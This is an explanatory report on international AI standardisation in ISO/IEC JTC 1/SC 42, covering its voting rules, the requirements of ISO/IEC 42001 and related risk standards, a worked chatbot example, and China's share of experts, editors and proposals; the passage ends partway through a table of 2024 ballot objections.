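# International AI standards as a channel for safety norms between China, Europe, the United States and other countries

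## How do national standards bodies agree on a common AI standard?

International AI standards set common terms, methods and requirements for the people who build, buy, run and audit AI systems. Many of them come from one committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), where the standards organisations of China, the United States, much of Europe and dozens of other countries draft and vote together. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI. Because Chinese, American and European experts edit the same drafts, SC 42 could be a channel for safety rules between governments that compete over AI. How useful it can be for this depends first on how its members reach agreement and on what their agreement obliges anyone to do.

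ISO and IEC define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition comes from their glossary, Guide 2, and is reproduced in the entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary. A company's internal safety policy is not a standard, even if it contains the same sentences as one, because no recognised body approved it and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

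The definition contains no duty to comply. A glossary kept by EGI, a federation of research computing centres, gives almost the same wording and adds that compliance is not compulsory. People who work on standards call their documents "normative", which can mislead. The Croatian standards body, HZN, explains in *Concepts, terms, definitions* that the word covers any document that provides rules, from a code of practice to a government regulation. A standard gains force when someone with power over its users requires it, such as when a legislature cites it in a law, a hospital writes it into a purchasing contract, or a large customer refuses suppliers who lack a certificate.

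### ISO, IEC, JTC 1 and SC 42

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers most fields of industry and services. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. Both are based in Geneva and consist of national bodies, one for each country. China's is SAC, a government agency, and the United States' is ANSI, a private non-profit.

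Computing falls between the fields of ISO and IEC, so they run a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026), about 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts take part, and over 500 standards are in development. JTC 1 divides its work among numbered subcommittees, including ones for coded character sets, programming languages and information security. SC 42 handles artificial intelligence.

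The *Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued this year in a single edition for both organisations, sets the rules for all national standards bodies. Each country has one vote in a joint committee, so Ireland's vote counts as much as that of the United States or China. If different organisations represent a country in ISO and IEC, they must form a single delegation.

A national body chooses its level of involvement in each committee. A P-member (participating member) must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. An O-member (observer) receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. A P-member that misses a ballot gets a reminder from the head office in Geneva, and becomes an observer if it does not reply satisfactorily within four weeks.

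SC 42 has grown steadily. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) gives 65 national bodies on one page, 40 participating and 25 observing, but 45 participating and 25 observing on another. Forty seems more likely, since it matches the total of 65, and two ballots that the committee's working group on trustworthiness reported the following month each drew exactly 40 responses, including abstentions. The plan also counts more than 800 individual experts, and more than a third of the national bodies it counts are from developing countries.

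Outside organisations can also join as liaisons. By June 2026 ISO listed 26 in the highest category, including the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and civil-society organisations. Liaisons in this category may propose new work and place experts in the drafting groups, but they cannot vote.

### The founding of SC 42

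JTC 1 created the subcommittee by resolution at its 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, Russia. The same resolution made Wael William Diab of the United States the chair, and Heather Benko of ANSI became committee manager, the official who runs the secretariat (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Both still held these posts in November 2024, and Diab's current term runs to the end of 2027.

The most consequential decision at the first meeting, held in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, was to ask ISO's technical management board to let the new committee work on "societal concerns". The board, which supervises all of ISO's committees, had excluded them from the committee's programme. The delegates acknowledged that the phrase was very broad and might go beyond the remit of an information technology committee. The board lifted the exclusion the same year. IEC's approval had included societal concerns from the start.

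The committee's next steps were typical of such work in speed and form. In October 2018, in Sunnyvale, California, it assigned societal concerns to two of its working groups. In April 2019, in Dublin, it approved a project on ethical and societal concerns. The resulting document appeared in 2022, four years after the Beijing meeting, as a technical report, a type of document that surveys a subject and sets no requirements.

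### From proposal to publication

A full international standard passes through the stages below. The conditions are those of the 2026 Directives, which came into force on 5 October.

| Stage | Document | Time for replies | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, and at least five of those in favour name experts |
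| Preparatory | Working draft | None fixed | The working group reaches consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks, for comments | The chair finds consensus among P-members |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | Final draft international standard | 6 weeks | The same two thresholds |

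ISO/IEC TS 12791, for example, deals with unwanted bias in machine-learning models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. In October 2021 the committee agreed to put the proposal for it to a ballot, and by 14 February 2022 the members had accepted it. Five approving members must name experts, a rule meant to stop a committee from voting for work that nobody intends to do.

The project then went to working group 3, which covers trustworthiness and has an Irish convenor, David Filip. In late 2024, the convenors of the other four standing groups came from Canada, the United States, Japan and China. National bodies appoint the experts in a working group, but the experts take part in a personal capacity and do not speak for their countries. They meet mostly by video call. Filip (2024), *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, reports 41 teleconferences in under six months, across about a dozen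 projects.

National bodies present their positions at the committee stage, when every member can comment on the draft and the committee must answer each comment. There is no ballot at this point. The chair decides whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement marked by "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. A delegation that keeps objecting has a right to a hearing and may appeal, but it cannot veto the draft, and the committee's leadership alone judges whether the objection comes from an "important part" of those affected. In case of doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

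This gives the chair and the secretariat real influence over procedure. Both must set aside their national positions, and the chair has no vote. Under the 2026 rules, the chair may also skip the committee stage without the committee's approval when the experts already agree. The secretariat nominates the next chair, and the P-members of JTC 1 must approve the nominee by a two-thirds majority. Most of these powers are subject to a check. For instance, if two P-members object to how the chair proposes to proceed after a round of comments, the draft goes to a meeting.

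TS 12791 was planned as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects still in development, so it skipped the enquiry stage and went straight to a final ballot. Comments on the first ballot led to substantive changes, which require a new vote. Filip reported in October 2024 that the second ballot had 28 votes in favour, 1 against and 11 abstentions. The text went forward to publication about 32 months after the members had accepted the proposal.

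Abstentions do not count, so the approval rate was 28 out of 29, or about 97 per cent, above the two-thirds required. The ballot took place under the previous edition of the rules, but votes were counted the same way. Filip's report confirms this with another vote, on whether to open a formal ballot for a standard on the risk management of generative AI. The result was 23 to 6 with 11 abstentions, and he gives the support as 79.3 per cent, which is 23 out of 29. Including abstentions would have given 57.5 per cent.

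The eleven abstentions do not necessarily mean that those national bodies opposed the text. The Directives encourage a national body to abstain when it lacks national consensus or expert input, and an abstention counts as participation. For a small standards body with no specialist in machine-learning bias, abstaining is the easiest way to remain a P-member (participating member). It is therefore hard to tell from such ballots how many countries have examined a text closely.

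Abstentions also reduce the number of votes needed to defeat a draft. If all forty P-members voted yes or no on a technical specification, fourteen would have to vote against it. If eleven abstained, ten would be enough. A full international standard is easier to block because it fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so eight negative votes out of 29 would stop it. At that stage, however, all national bodies may vote, including those outside the committee, so the total can be larger. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons. If only China and the United States voted against a draft, it would still pass.

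A full standard takes more steps than a technical specification (TS). ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information people may need about an AI system, was accepted as a full standard project in February 2022, a day after TS 12791. By October 2024, TS 12791 was ready for publication, but the group was still working through the comments that national bodies had sent with their enquiry votes on ISO/IEC 12792. That standard still had to go through a final ballot. The text cannot change in substance at that stage, and the committee keeps any further comments for the next revision.

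### How long a project may take

For years, a committee launching a project chose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months. SC 42's trustworthiness projects kept moving to the 36-month timetable. TS 12791 switched to it to make room for a second ballot. A standard on AI-enhanced nudging, the use of AI to steer people's choices, began on the 18-month timetable, but its developers asked for 36 months after difficult comments in the first ballot. A text on testing neural networks made the same move after the group cancelled two meetings because nobody had contributed material.

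These tracks no longer exist. *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), a circular to national bodies from ISO's director of standardisation and technical policy, announced a single limit in their place. Every project must now reach its approval stage within 36 months, and an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The central office cancels any project that misses the limit or has not reached the enquiry stage six months before the limit. Ideas not yet formally proposed lapse after 24 months. The report later considers whether three years suits a technology that changes as fast as AI.

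The 2026 rules also created a shorter route, an adoption process that replaces JTC 1's former fast track. The committees and recognised outside organisations can use it to submit a finished document for approval as an international standard if the document fills a gap in the programme.

### Three kinds of document

Any letters after "ISO/IEC" in a document's number show how much agreement was needed to publish it and whether it can contain requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such letters because it is an international standard, so it went through the full sequence of ballots and can contain requirements that an auditor can check.

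A committee publishes a technical specification (TS) when the subject is still developing, or when a draft standard has failed its ballot and the members want to save the work. It too may contain requirements, but approval needs only two-thirds of the P-members voting, without the further limit on votes against. Several technical specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as none contradicts an existing international standard. TS 8200, on the controllability of automated AI systems, is one example of a technical specification.

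TR stands for technical report, a document that informs but sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. Most of the committee's early publications on trustworthiness were technical reports, including its overviews of trustworthiness, bias and ethical concerns. A government that refers to "an ISO text" on some danger may therefore mean a binding-style requirement, a provisional one or a survey of the literature. The difference matters a good deal for any claim that a safety norm has spread.

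### Mirror committees

Each country has one vote, and most decide how to cast it through a mirror committee, a national group of companies, researchers, officials and sometimes consumer advocates. This group follows an international committee, nominates experts for that committee's working groups and prepares the national position. The Directives let each country choose how to organize this process but require it to take account of all relevant domestic interests.

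China's mirror committee, SAC/TC 28/SC 42, is a subcommittee of the national committee for information technology and was deliberately given the same number as its international counterpart. In the United States, the committee INCITS/AI covers SC 42. It is part of INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which administers the American group for JTC 1, according to ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025). The United States does not take part in every JTC 1 group. In an INCITS table that pairs these groups with American ones, some of the minor advisory groups are marked "No US participation".

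BIS's *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*, from the Indian standards body, reviews whether each of the country's experts still contributes. It notes that one expert, who had offered to work on the committee's terminology standard, should stay, and it marks several who had volunteered for other texts "No further response". Lists of registered experts can therefore overstate how many people do the drafting, though governments and analysts sometimes use them to measure a country's influence.

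Germany, France, Ireland and other European countries vote in SC 42 through their own national bodies, each with a mirror committee. Europe also has a regional AI committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run jointly to write European standards. JTC 21 has no vote in SC 42, but the two cooperate under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, which lets one side lead a project while both hold ballots on it. TS 12791 needed its longer timetable partly because the second ballot also involved JTC 21. The nudging standard began in JTC 21 and then moved to SC 42, which took the lead, so a text can enter the international process with much of its European drafting already done.

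### Process norms and frontier-risk norms

The same two-thirds vote can approve a vocabulary, a method for testing neural networks or a limit on what an AI developer may release. People often group two kinds of rule together as "AI safety standards", but judging what SC 42 spreads between countries requires telling them apart.

A process norm is a rule about the procedures an organisation must have. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and keep a record of the assessment. The organisation decides which risks matter and how much of each it will accept. A bank with a credit-scoring model and a laboratory that trains the world's most capable models can therefore both meet the requirement with very different results.

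A frontier-risk norm identifies a severe danger from the most capable AI and specifies what developers must test, or the level of danger at which they must act or stop. For example, a standard could require developers to test each new model before release for its ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and to withhold the model if that help exceeds a level set in the standard.

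A delegate can vote for a process norm without taking a position on which AI systems are dangerous, since each organisation decides that for itself. For a frontier-risk norm to pass, two-thirds of the voting members must agree on the danger, the test and the threshold all at once. If its sponsors want a full international standard, a quarter of the votes can defeat it.

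## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk standards beside it require?

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work but contains no test that an AI product must pass. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 for organisations of any size or type that provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national standards body, reprints the full text as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

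Two other standards cover the most difficult parts of ISO/IEC 42001 in more detail. ISO/IEC 23894 covers managing the risks of AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing its effects on people and society. Both are guidance, so a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following them.

### The seven clauses of requirements

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. The clause numbers, titles and much of the wording come from a template shared by ISO's management system standards, including ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of these standards has procedures for controlling documents and auditing itself, and can extend them to AI.

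Clause 4, on context, requires an organisation to determine its role for each AI system, such as developing, supplying or only using it. The organisation must also identify the parties with an interest in its AI, such as customers and regulators, and decide which of their requirements its management system will address. It must then set the management system's boundary in writing. The boundary may cover a single department, in which case "top management" means the people who run that department. The clause also requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant, a requirement that presumably comes from the shared template.

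Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and commits it to meeting "applicable requirements", which include the law. Top management must also make someone responsible for conformity with the standard and for reporting on how the management system performs.

Clause 6, on planning, covers decisions about risk. The organisation writes criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses each risk's possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, and estimates the likelihood where it can. It compares the results with its criteria and chooses how to treat the risks it wants to reduce. Management must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains.

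The same clause requires a separate assessment of how each AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. A risk assessment starts from the organisation's AI objectives and looks for whatever could help or hinder them, while an impact assessment starts from the people the system affects. The organisation must consider the impact results when it assesses risk, but it decides how much weight to give them.

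Clause 7, on support, requires sufficient resources, evidence that staff are competent, and control over documents. Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans and to repeat the assessments "at planned intervals" or when significant changes occur. It must also control any outside products and services its AI depends on. Clause 9, on evaluation, requires it to measure performance, conduct internal audits and report the results to top management. Clause 10, on improvement, requires it to correct any failure to meet a requirement, look for the cause, check whether something similar could happen elsewhere and keep a record of what it did.

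These clauses don't specify how often audits or assessments must happen. A bank could reassess its systems every month and a small retailer every two years, and both would meet the requirements as written if they kept to their plans.

### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups. A control is any measure that changes a risk or keeps it at its current level, such as a policy, procedure or technical device.

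| Group | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess the effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Keep event logs, at least while the system is in use |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
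| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use | 3 | Use a system only as its documentation intends |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Check that suppliers fit the organisation's approach to responsible AI |

The verb "document" appears in 25 of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001. None of the 38 sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum error rate or a minimum number of tests.

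An organisation does not have to use every control in Annex A. It first works out which controls its risk treatment needs, then compares them with Annex A to check that it has not missed any it needs. If Annex A is not enough, it adds controls of its own. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the organisation has included and left out. It can justify leaving a control out by showing that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, or that no law or other external requirement calls for it.

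An organisation can therefore drop many controls, but it must give a reason for each. An auditor can compare these reasons with the risk assessment and ask, for example, why a company that trains its own models has no process for tracing its data. This check depends on the quality of the risk assessment, because a missing control will look justified if the company never identified the risk it addresses.

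### Requirements and guidance

ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. An organisation that claims conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10. The controls in Annex A also use "shall", but an organisation must apply only those it has found necessary.

Annex B explains how to put each control into practice. Like Annex A, it is labelled "normative", but its introduction describes it as guidance that organisations may modify or replace without having to justify doing so. The annex uses "should" for every control except one, on preparing data, where "shall" looks like a drafting slip. Annexes C and D, which list possible objectives, sources of risk and sectors, are for information only.

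Much of the demanding content is in Annex B. For example, the Annex A control on reporting concerns requires only that a process exist, so a company could argue that it had met the control by setting up an email address that goes straight to the head of the AI team. Annex B adds that staff should be able to report confidentially or anonymously, that qualified people with powers to investigate should handle the reports, and that the organisation should protect everyone involved from reprisals.

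ISO/IEC 42001 makes only one other document part of its requirements, the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. It mentions ISO/IEC 23894 in notes and does not mention ISO/IEC 42005, which did not yet exist.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and the general risk standard

ISO 31000 is ISO's general guideline on risk management, for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, applies it to AI. The European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), follows ISO 31000 clause by clause, and many of its clauses are a single sentence that refers the reader to the same clause of ISO 31000. It takes over eight principles of risk management and adds no advice specific to AI for three of them.

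The additions concern ways AI differs from other technology. Some systems keep learning after release, so a risk assessment can become outdated even if nobody changes the product. Organisations have little past experience from which to estimate how often failures occur. A system may also affect more people than the developer expected, including some who have no dealings with the organisation. The standard also recommends that every organisation keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI. Without one, it can easily overlook a tool that a single department bought.

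The process has six main steps, with consultation and record-keeping throughout.

1. The organisation sets the scope and criteria, which determine how serious a risk must be before it acts.
2. It identifies risks by considering its objectives and the possible sources of trouble. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, the objectives to consider include accountability, fairness, environmental impact and the quality of training and test data.
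3. It analyses each risk, which means estimating the consequences and the likelihood.
4. It evaluates the risk by comparing that estimate with the criteria from the first step.
5. It treats the risk. Nemko, a testing and certification company, describes four options: changing the system to reduce the risk, giving up the function that causes it, sharing the risk with another party, or accepting it.
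6. It monitors the result and begins again when circumstances change.

The governing body, usually a board, decides how much risk the organisation will take overall and leaves managers to identify, assess and treat individual risks. No outside body has a say in any of this unless the law gives it one.

ISO/IEC 42001 even lets each organisation adopt a view of risk that suits its own context. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, so an unexpected profit is a risk in the same sense as an injury. Safety engineers normally use the word only for harm, and an organisation can choose that definition instead. ISO/IEC 23894 warns that the difference between the two meanings often causes confusion.

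### ISO/IEC 42005 and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, but covers it in a few sentences and prescribes no method. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on how to do one. ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a further standard, describes a draft of ISO/IEC 42005 as helping organisations assess how an AI system and its foreseeable applications can affect individuals and societies, and make this assessment part of their risk management and management system.

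Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 outlines what an impact assessment could contain. The organisation should decide what triggers an assessment, who carries it out and whether the result can delay a release. It should consider the system's effects on people's legal position, life opportunities, physical and psychological well-being and human rights, including effects on groups with particular needs, such as children, elderly people, people with impairments and workers. The annex's examples of effects on society include greenhouse gas emissions and misinformation in elections.

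The risk to a company can differ greatly from the impact on other people. If a wrong answer from an automated adviser costs a customer a month's rent, the company may face only a complaint and a refund. If the company assessed only its own financial risk, it would rate the event as trivial. In the impact assessment, it records the customer's loss, which it must then consider.

### One chatbot, from scope to internal audit

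Suppose an electricity supplier wants a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. It rents a language model from a technology company and connects the model to its tariff documents and customer accounts.

The supplier first limits the scope of the management system to its customer-service department and records its two roles, as a customer of the technology company and as a provider of an AI service to households. Its interested parties include those households, its call-centre staff, the energy regulator and the data protection authority. While compiling the inventory that ISO/IEC 23894 recommends, the supplier finds a second AI tool, which forecasts electricity demand. It leaves this tool out of scope, which it may do if it has considered the relevant issues and requirements.

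Next, the supplier's management adopts an AI policy and sets objectives, choosing the figures itself. It wants the chatbot to handle half of all enquiries without staff, and any customer who asks for a person to reach one within five minutes.

For the impact assessment, it asks whom the chatbot could harm. Elderly customers might not realise they are talking to a machine. A household in debt might receive false advice about how to avoid disconnection. A stranger might trick the chatbot into revealing someone's address. Call-centre staff might lose work.

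In the risk assessment, the supplier uses these findings and looks for other sources of risk. The ISO/IEC proposal on generative AI lists several that apply to a chatbot, including invented answers, leaks of sensitive information, attacks through the text users type, and over-reliance on the system. The supplier then sets its limits and decides how to treat the risks.

| Risk | Limit set by the supplier | Treatment | Related Annex A control |
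|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong opening hours or tariff details | 3 wrong answers in 100 | Accept the risk and check a sample of answers every week | Operation and monitoring |
| False advice about disconnection | None tolerated | Remove the topic from the chatbot and send these customers to staff | Intended use |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | None tolerated | Change the system so that it can open only the account of the customer who has logged in | Requirements and specification |
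| A new model version that behaves differently | No change without notice | Share the risk through a contract that requires notice and compensation | Suppliers |

A senior manager signs the plan and accepts the remaining risk, including the error rate of three wrong answers in a hundred, which nobody outside the company has to agree to.

In its statement of applicability, the supplier then includes the controls on telling users about the system, keeping event logs and communicating incidents. It leaves out the control on managing data for the development of AI systems, because it does not train the model. It keeps the control on data quality, which also covers data used to operate a system, because an outdated tariff document would produce wrong answers. If it later trained the model further on customers' chats, its reason for leaving out the development control would no longer hold.

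Once the chatbot is running, the supplier logs conversations, samples the answers and tells users they are talking to an AI system. Under the guidance in Annex B, it should also ask the technology company for documentation, and for corrections if the model does not perform as intended. How much the supplier gets will depend on the contract and its bargaining power.

After a year, an internal auditor examines the system. The auditor may be an employee or an outside consultant, but must be impartial. The auditor finds in the logs that the technology company replaced the model in March, and that the supplier learned of this from its own weekly sample. Clause 8 requires a new risk assessment after a significant change, and nobody did one, so the auditor records a nonconformity. The supplier reassesses the chatbot, enforces the notice clause in its contract and checks whether the same thing has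 happened with other software in the department. Top management then reviews the case. If the supplier wanted a certificate, an outside certifier would normally come in only after this review.

The audit found a fault that could have harmed customers. But an auditor who thought an error rate of 3% was too high would have no clause to cite, unless a law, a contract or the supplier's own policy set a lower limit. A competitor that accepted a 10% error rate for the same chatbot could also conform to the standard.

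### Why the form suits countries with different laws

ISO/IEC 42001 treats the law as an input to an organisation's own procedures. The organisation must determine the external issues that affect its AI, and the notes give examples such as prohibited uses, regulators' decisions and local "culture, traditions, values, norms and ethics". If one government requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines and another requires them to refuse certain political subjects, a company in each country enters its government's rule at the same point in the same procedure. Neither government has to accept the other's rule to approve the standard.

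Values get much the same treatment. Fairness appears in the lists of possible objectives, with no test for whether a system is fair. If an organisation chooses fairness as an objective, Annex B advises it to build fairness into its specifications, data, training and testing. One company could take fairness to mean equal error rates for men and women, and another equal treatment of applicants with the same qualifications. These aims can conflict, and the standard does not settle which is right.

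National editions of ISO/IEC 42001 show that the text needs little adaptation. The Indian foreword notes only two differences in convention. Readers should take "International Standard" to mean "Indian Standard", and the text uses a comma as its decimal marker where Indian practice is a point. Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024) is also an identical adoption. In March 2026, CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, "without any modification". Their rules require the standards organisations of 34 countries, from Iceland to Türkiye, to give it the status of a national standard, which does not oblige any company to use it.

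The text contains value judgements. Organisations that follow it are expected to consider people outside the company and foreseeable misuse, which a purely commercial risk assessment might omit. The text's guidance also refers to "universal human rights" and to protection for people who report concerns. Governments disagree about both, but the wording is advisory, so a government that dislikes it can adopt the standard without enforcing those passages.

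The standard also has a practical benefit, because a buyer in Germany can ask a supplier in India for its statement of applicability and know what kind of document to expect, although the standard requires the supplier to make its controls available to outsiders only "as appropriate". The buyer would still have to read the supplier's risk criteria to know how safe the product is.

### Revisions and amendments in 2025 and 2026

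Neither of the 2023 standards appears to have changed. In July 2026, the British standards catalogue still listed the original edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system* (2023) as current. In April, Singapore's standards shop also listed the original edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) as current. ISO normally reviews its standards at least every five years, so both are due for review by 2028.

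Most of the activity has been in supporting documents. In its September 2024 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 listed ideas for auditing guidelines, implementation guidance and a handbook for small companies, all based on ISO/IEC 42001. Such documents can change how companies and auditors interpret the requirements without changing the requirements.

Generative AI is the main gap that the committee has tried to fill. The ISO/IEC proposal of October 2024 argued that ISO/IEC 42001 had no controls for the risks of generative systems, and that ISO/IEC 23894 listed neither objectives nor sources of risk specific to them. Its sponsors had to show a gap to justify a new project, but the text of ISO/IEC 42001 supports them. The standard gives poisoned training data, theft of a model and reconstruction of data from a model as examples of security threats specific to AI, but it does not mention attacks through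 a user's prompt, which are among the most obvious threats to the electricity supplier's chatbot. The supplier would still have to look for such threats because its duty to assess risk is general, but the list would not help it.

Because the proposed document was a separate technical specification, it would not have changed either standard. Its timetable ran to January 2027. The committee was also working on an amendment to the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, that defines generative AI. When a standard cites another by date, only the cited edition applies. ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, so the amendment would not automatically become part of it.

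## Who writes the committee's texts, and how large is China's part?

Chinese experts lead the committee's project on generative AI, and between late 2024 and late 2025 China gained a second post leading a working group. Analysts disagree about whether such posts let China decide what the standards contain. The answer depends largely on how a country influences a text, which it can do in five ways.

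### How a country influences a text

A committee member can propose a project by filling in a form, attaching an outline and nominating a project editor. If the members accept the project, the experts usually start from that outline. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observe that people who write early drafts often have an outsized effect on the final standard.

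A country can also supply the editor, who maintains the draft between meetings and writes the group's decisions into it. The editor cannot keep a requirement that the group has rejected, but most comments amend existing sentences, so the first wording tends to survive where nobody objects.

The convenor of a working group runs its calls and judges when its experts agree. Working groups recommend which proposals the committee should put to a ballot, so a convenor has some influence over which projects start.

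The working groups hold so many video calls that a country with two experts must choose which drafts to follow, while a country with thirty can have someone on every call.

Size gives no advantage in the vote itself, where each country counts once. A large country can hope to do better during drafting.

### China's experts and posts

The best public figures on China's part come from SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, a project funded by the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and Europe's three standards organisations. SESEC follows China's mirror committee and reports what officials say at its meetings. Its *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) gives a figure of 106 Chinese experts registered with SC 42 in July 2025, after the mirror committee recruited 23 in 2024. Its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025)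 puts the number at over 100 in December.

SC 42 counted more than 800 experts in 2024, so China supplies roughly one in eight. If the other 39 participating countries shared the rest equally, each would have about 18. But some registered experts may be inactive, as the Indian standards body found when it reviewed its own list.

There appears to be no public count of experts from the United States, Germany, Japan, Korea or India. JTC 1 gives only a total for all its subcommittees. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* mentions over 350 experts from 70 countries at SC 42's 2025 plenary in New Delhi, but gives no breakdown by country. China may well have the largest group of experts, but nobody can confirm this from public figures.

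Leadership posts are easier to count than contributions to the texts. A list of officers published in November 2024 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024) shows China convening one of the five standing working groups, WG 5 on computational approaches. Ning Sun, previously the group's secretary, took over as convenor in 2022 from Tangli Liu, also of China. By December 2025, according to SESEC, China also convened WG 2, the group on data. All of WG 2's past and current convenors on the 2024 list were American.

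Ireland, with about five million people, also convenes two of the five groups. At their October 2024 meeting in Versailles, the members appointed Irish convenors to the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness until 2027, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Japan convenes the fifth, on use cases and applications. In November 2024, SC 42's convenors in its joint groups with other committees came from Britain, Japan, Italy, France and Switzerland.

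The United States therefore no longer convenes a standing group, but it holds the committee's chair and secretariat, which carry more procedural power. ANSI also runs the secretariat of the parent committee, JTC 1. ISO's management board has appointed ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, to chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026).

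### Editors and published texts

In Versailles the members also re-appointed editors for 27 projects. Two of the editors represented China. The United States, Canada and India also had two each, while Germany, Britain and Japan had four each. In a similar list from October 2020, China had one editor out of eleven, so its share stayed below a tenth while the committee's programme more than doubled. Such lists can miss projects that have just finished or are about to start.

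The table combines these posts with the six proposals for new projects that the Versailles meeting sent to a ballot. It counts each editor under the country listed beside their name in the committee's records, and each proposal under the country of its proposed editor.

| Country | Standing groups convened, end of 2025 | Editors re-appointed, October 2024 | Proposals sent to a ballot, October 2024 |
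|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ireland | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Korea | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| India | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| United States (also chair and secretariat) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Australia, Austria, France, Sweden | 0 | 1 each | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 27 | 6 |

The subjects of the texts matter as much as their number. Germans edited the amendment to the vocabulary standard, the guidance on impact assessment (ISO/IEC 42005) and the rules for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. One of them, Peter Deussen, had earlier edited ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. These texts determine how companies and auditors talk about risk, and none of them had a Chinese editor.

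The texts that Chinese experts have led are mostly more technical. SESEC lists six published ones:

- two full standards, on a process for data quality and on the architecture of knowledge engineering, which means building systems that reason over organised facts
- two technical specifications, on measuring how well a model classifies things and on the controllability of automated AI systems
- two technical reports, on machine-learning hardware and on computational approaches to AI

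ISO's page for the committee links 59 of the committee's standards to UN development goals, which suggests that China has led about a tenth of the published texts.

Five more Chinese-led texts were in progress in December 2025. One revises the specification on measuring classification, so the eleven texts cover ten subjects. The others deal with describing models, making training more efficient, adding outside knowledge to pretrained models, and the risks of generative AI. Only the text on generative AI risks and the published specification on controllability are directly about safety.

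### Proposals and votes

ISO and IEC do not publish how each country votes on a draft. The Versailles resolutions give an unusual view of national positions because they name the countries that objected to or abstained on each decision. The table shows the six proposals that went to a ballot.

| Proposed text | Country of the proposed editor | Objections | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for describing machine-learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
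| Removing identifying details from training data | India | United States | 1 |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | 3 |
| A template for documenting ethical implications | Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | 2 |
| Teamwork between people and machines | Japan | None | 1 |
| Data quality of generative AI output | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | 4 |

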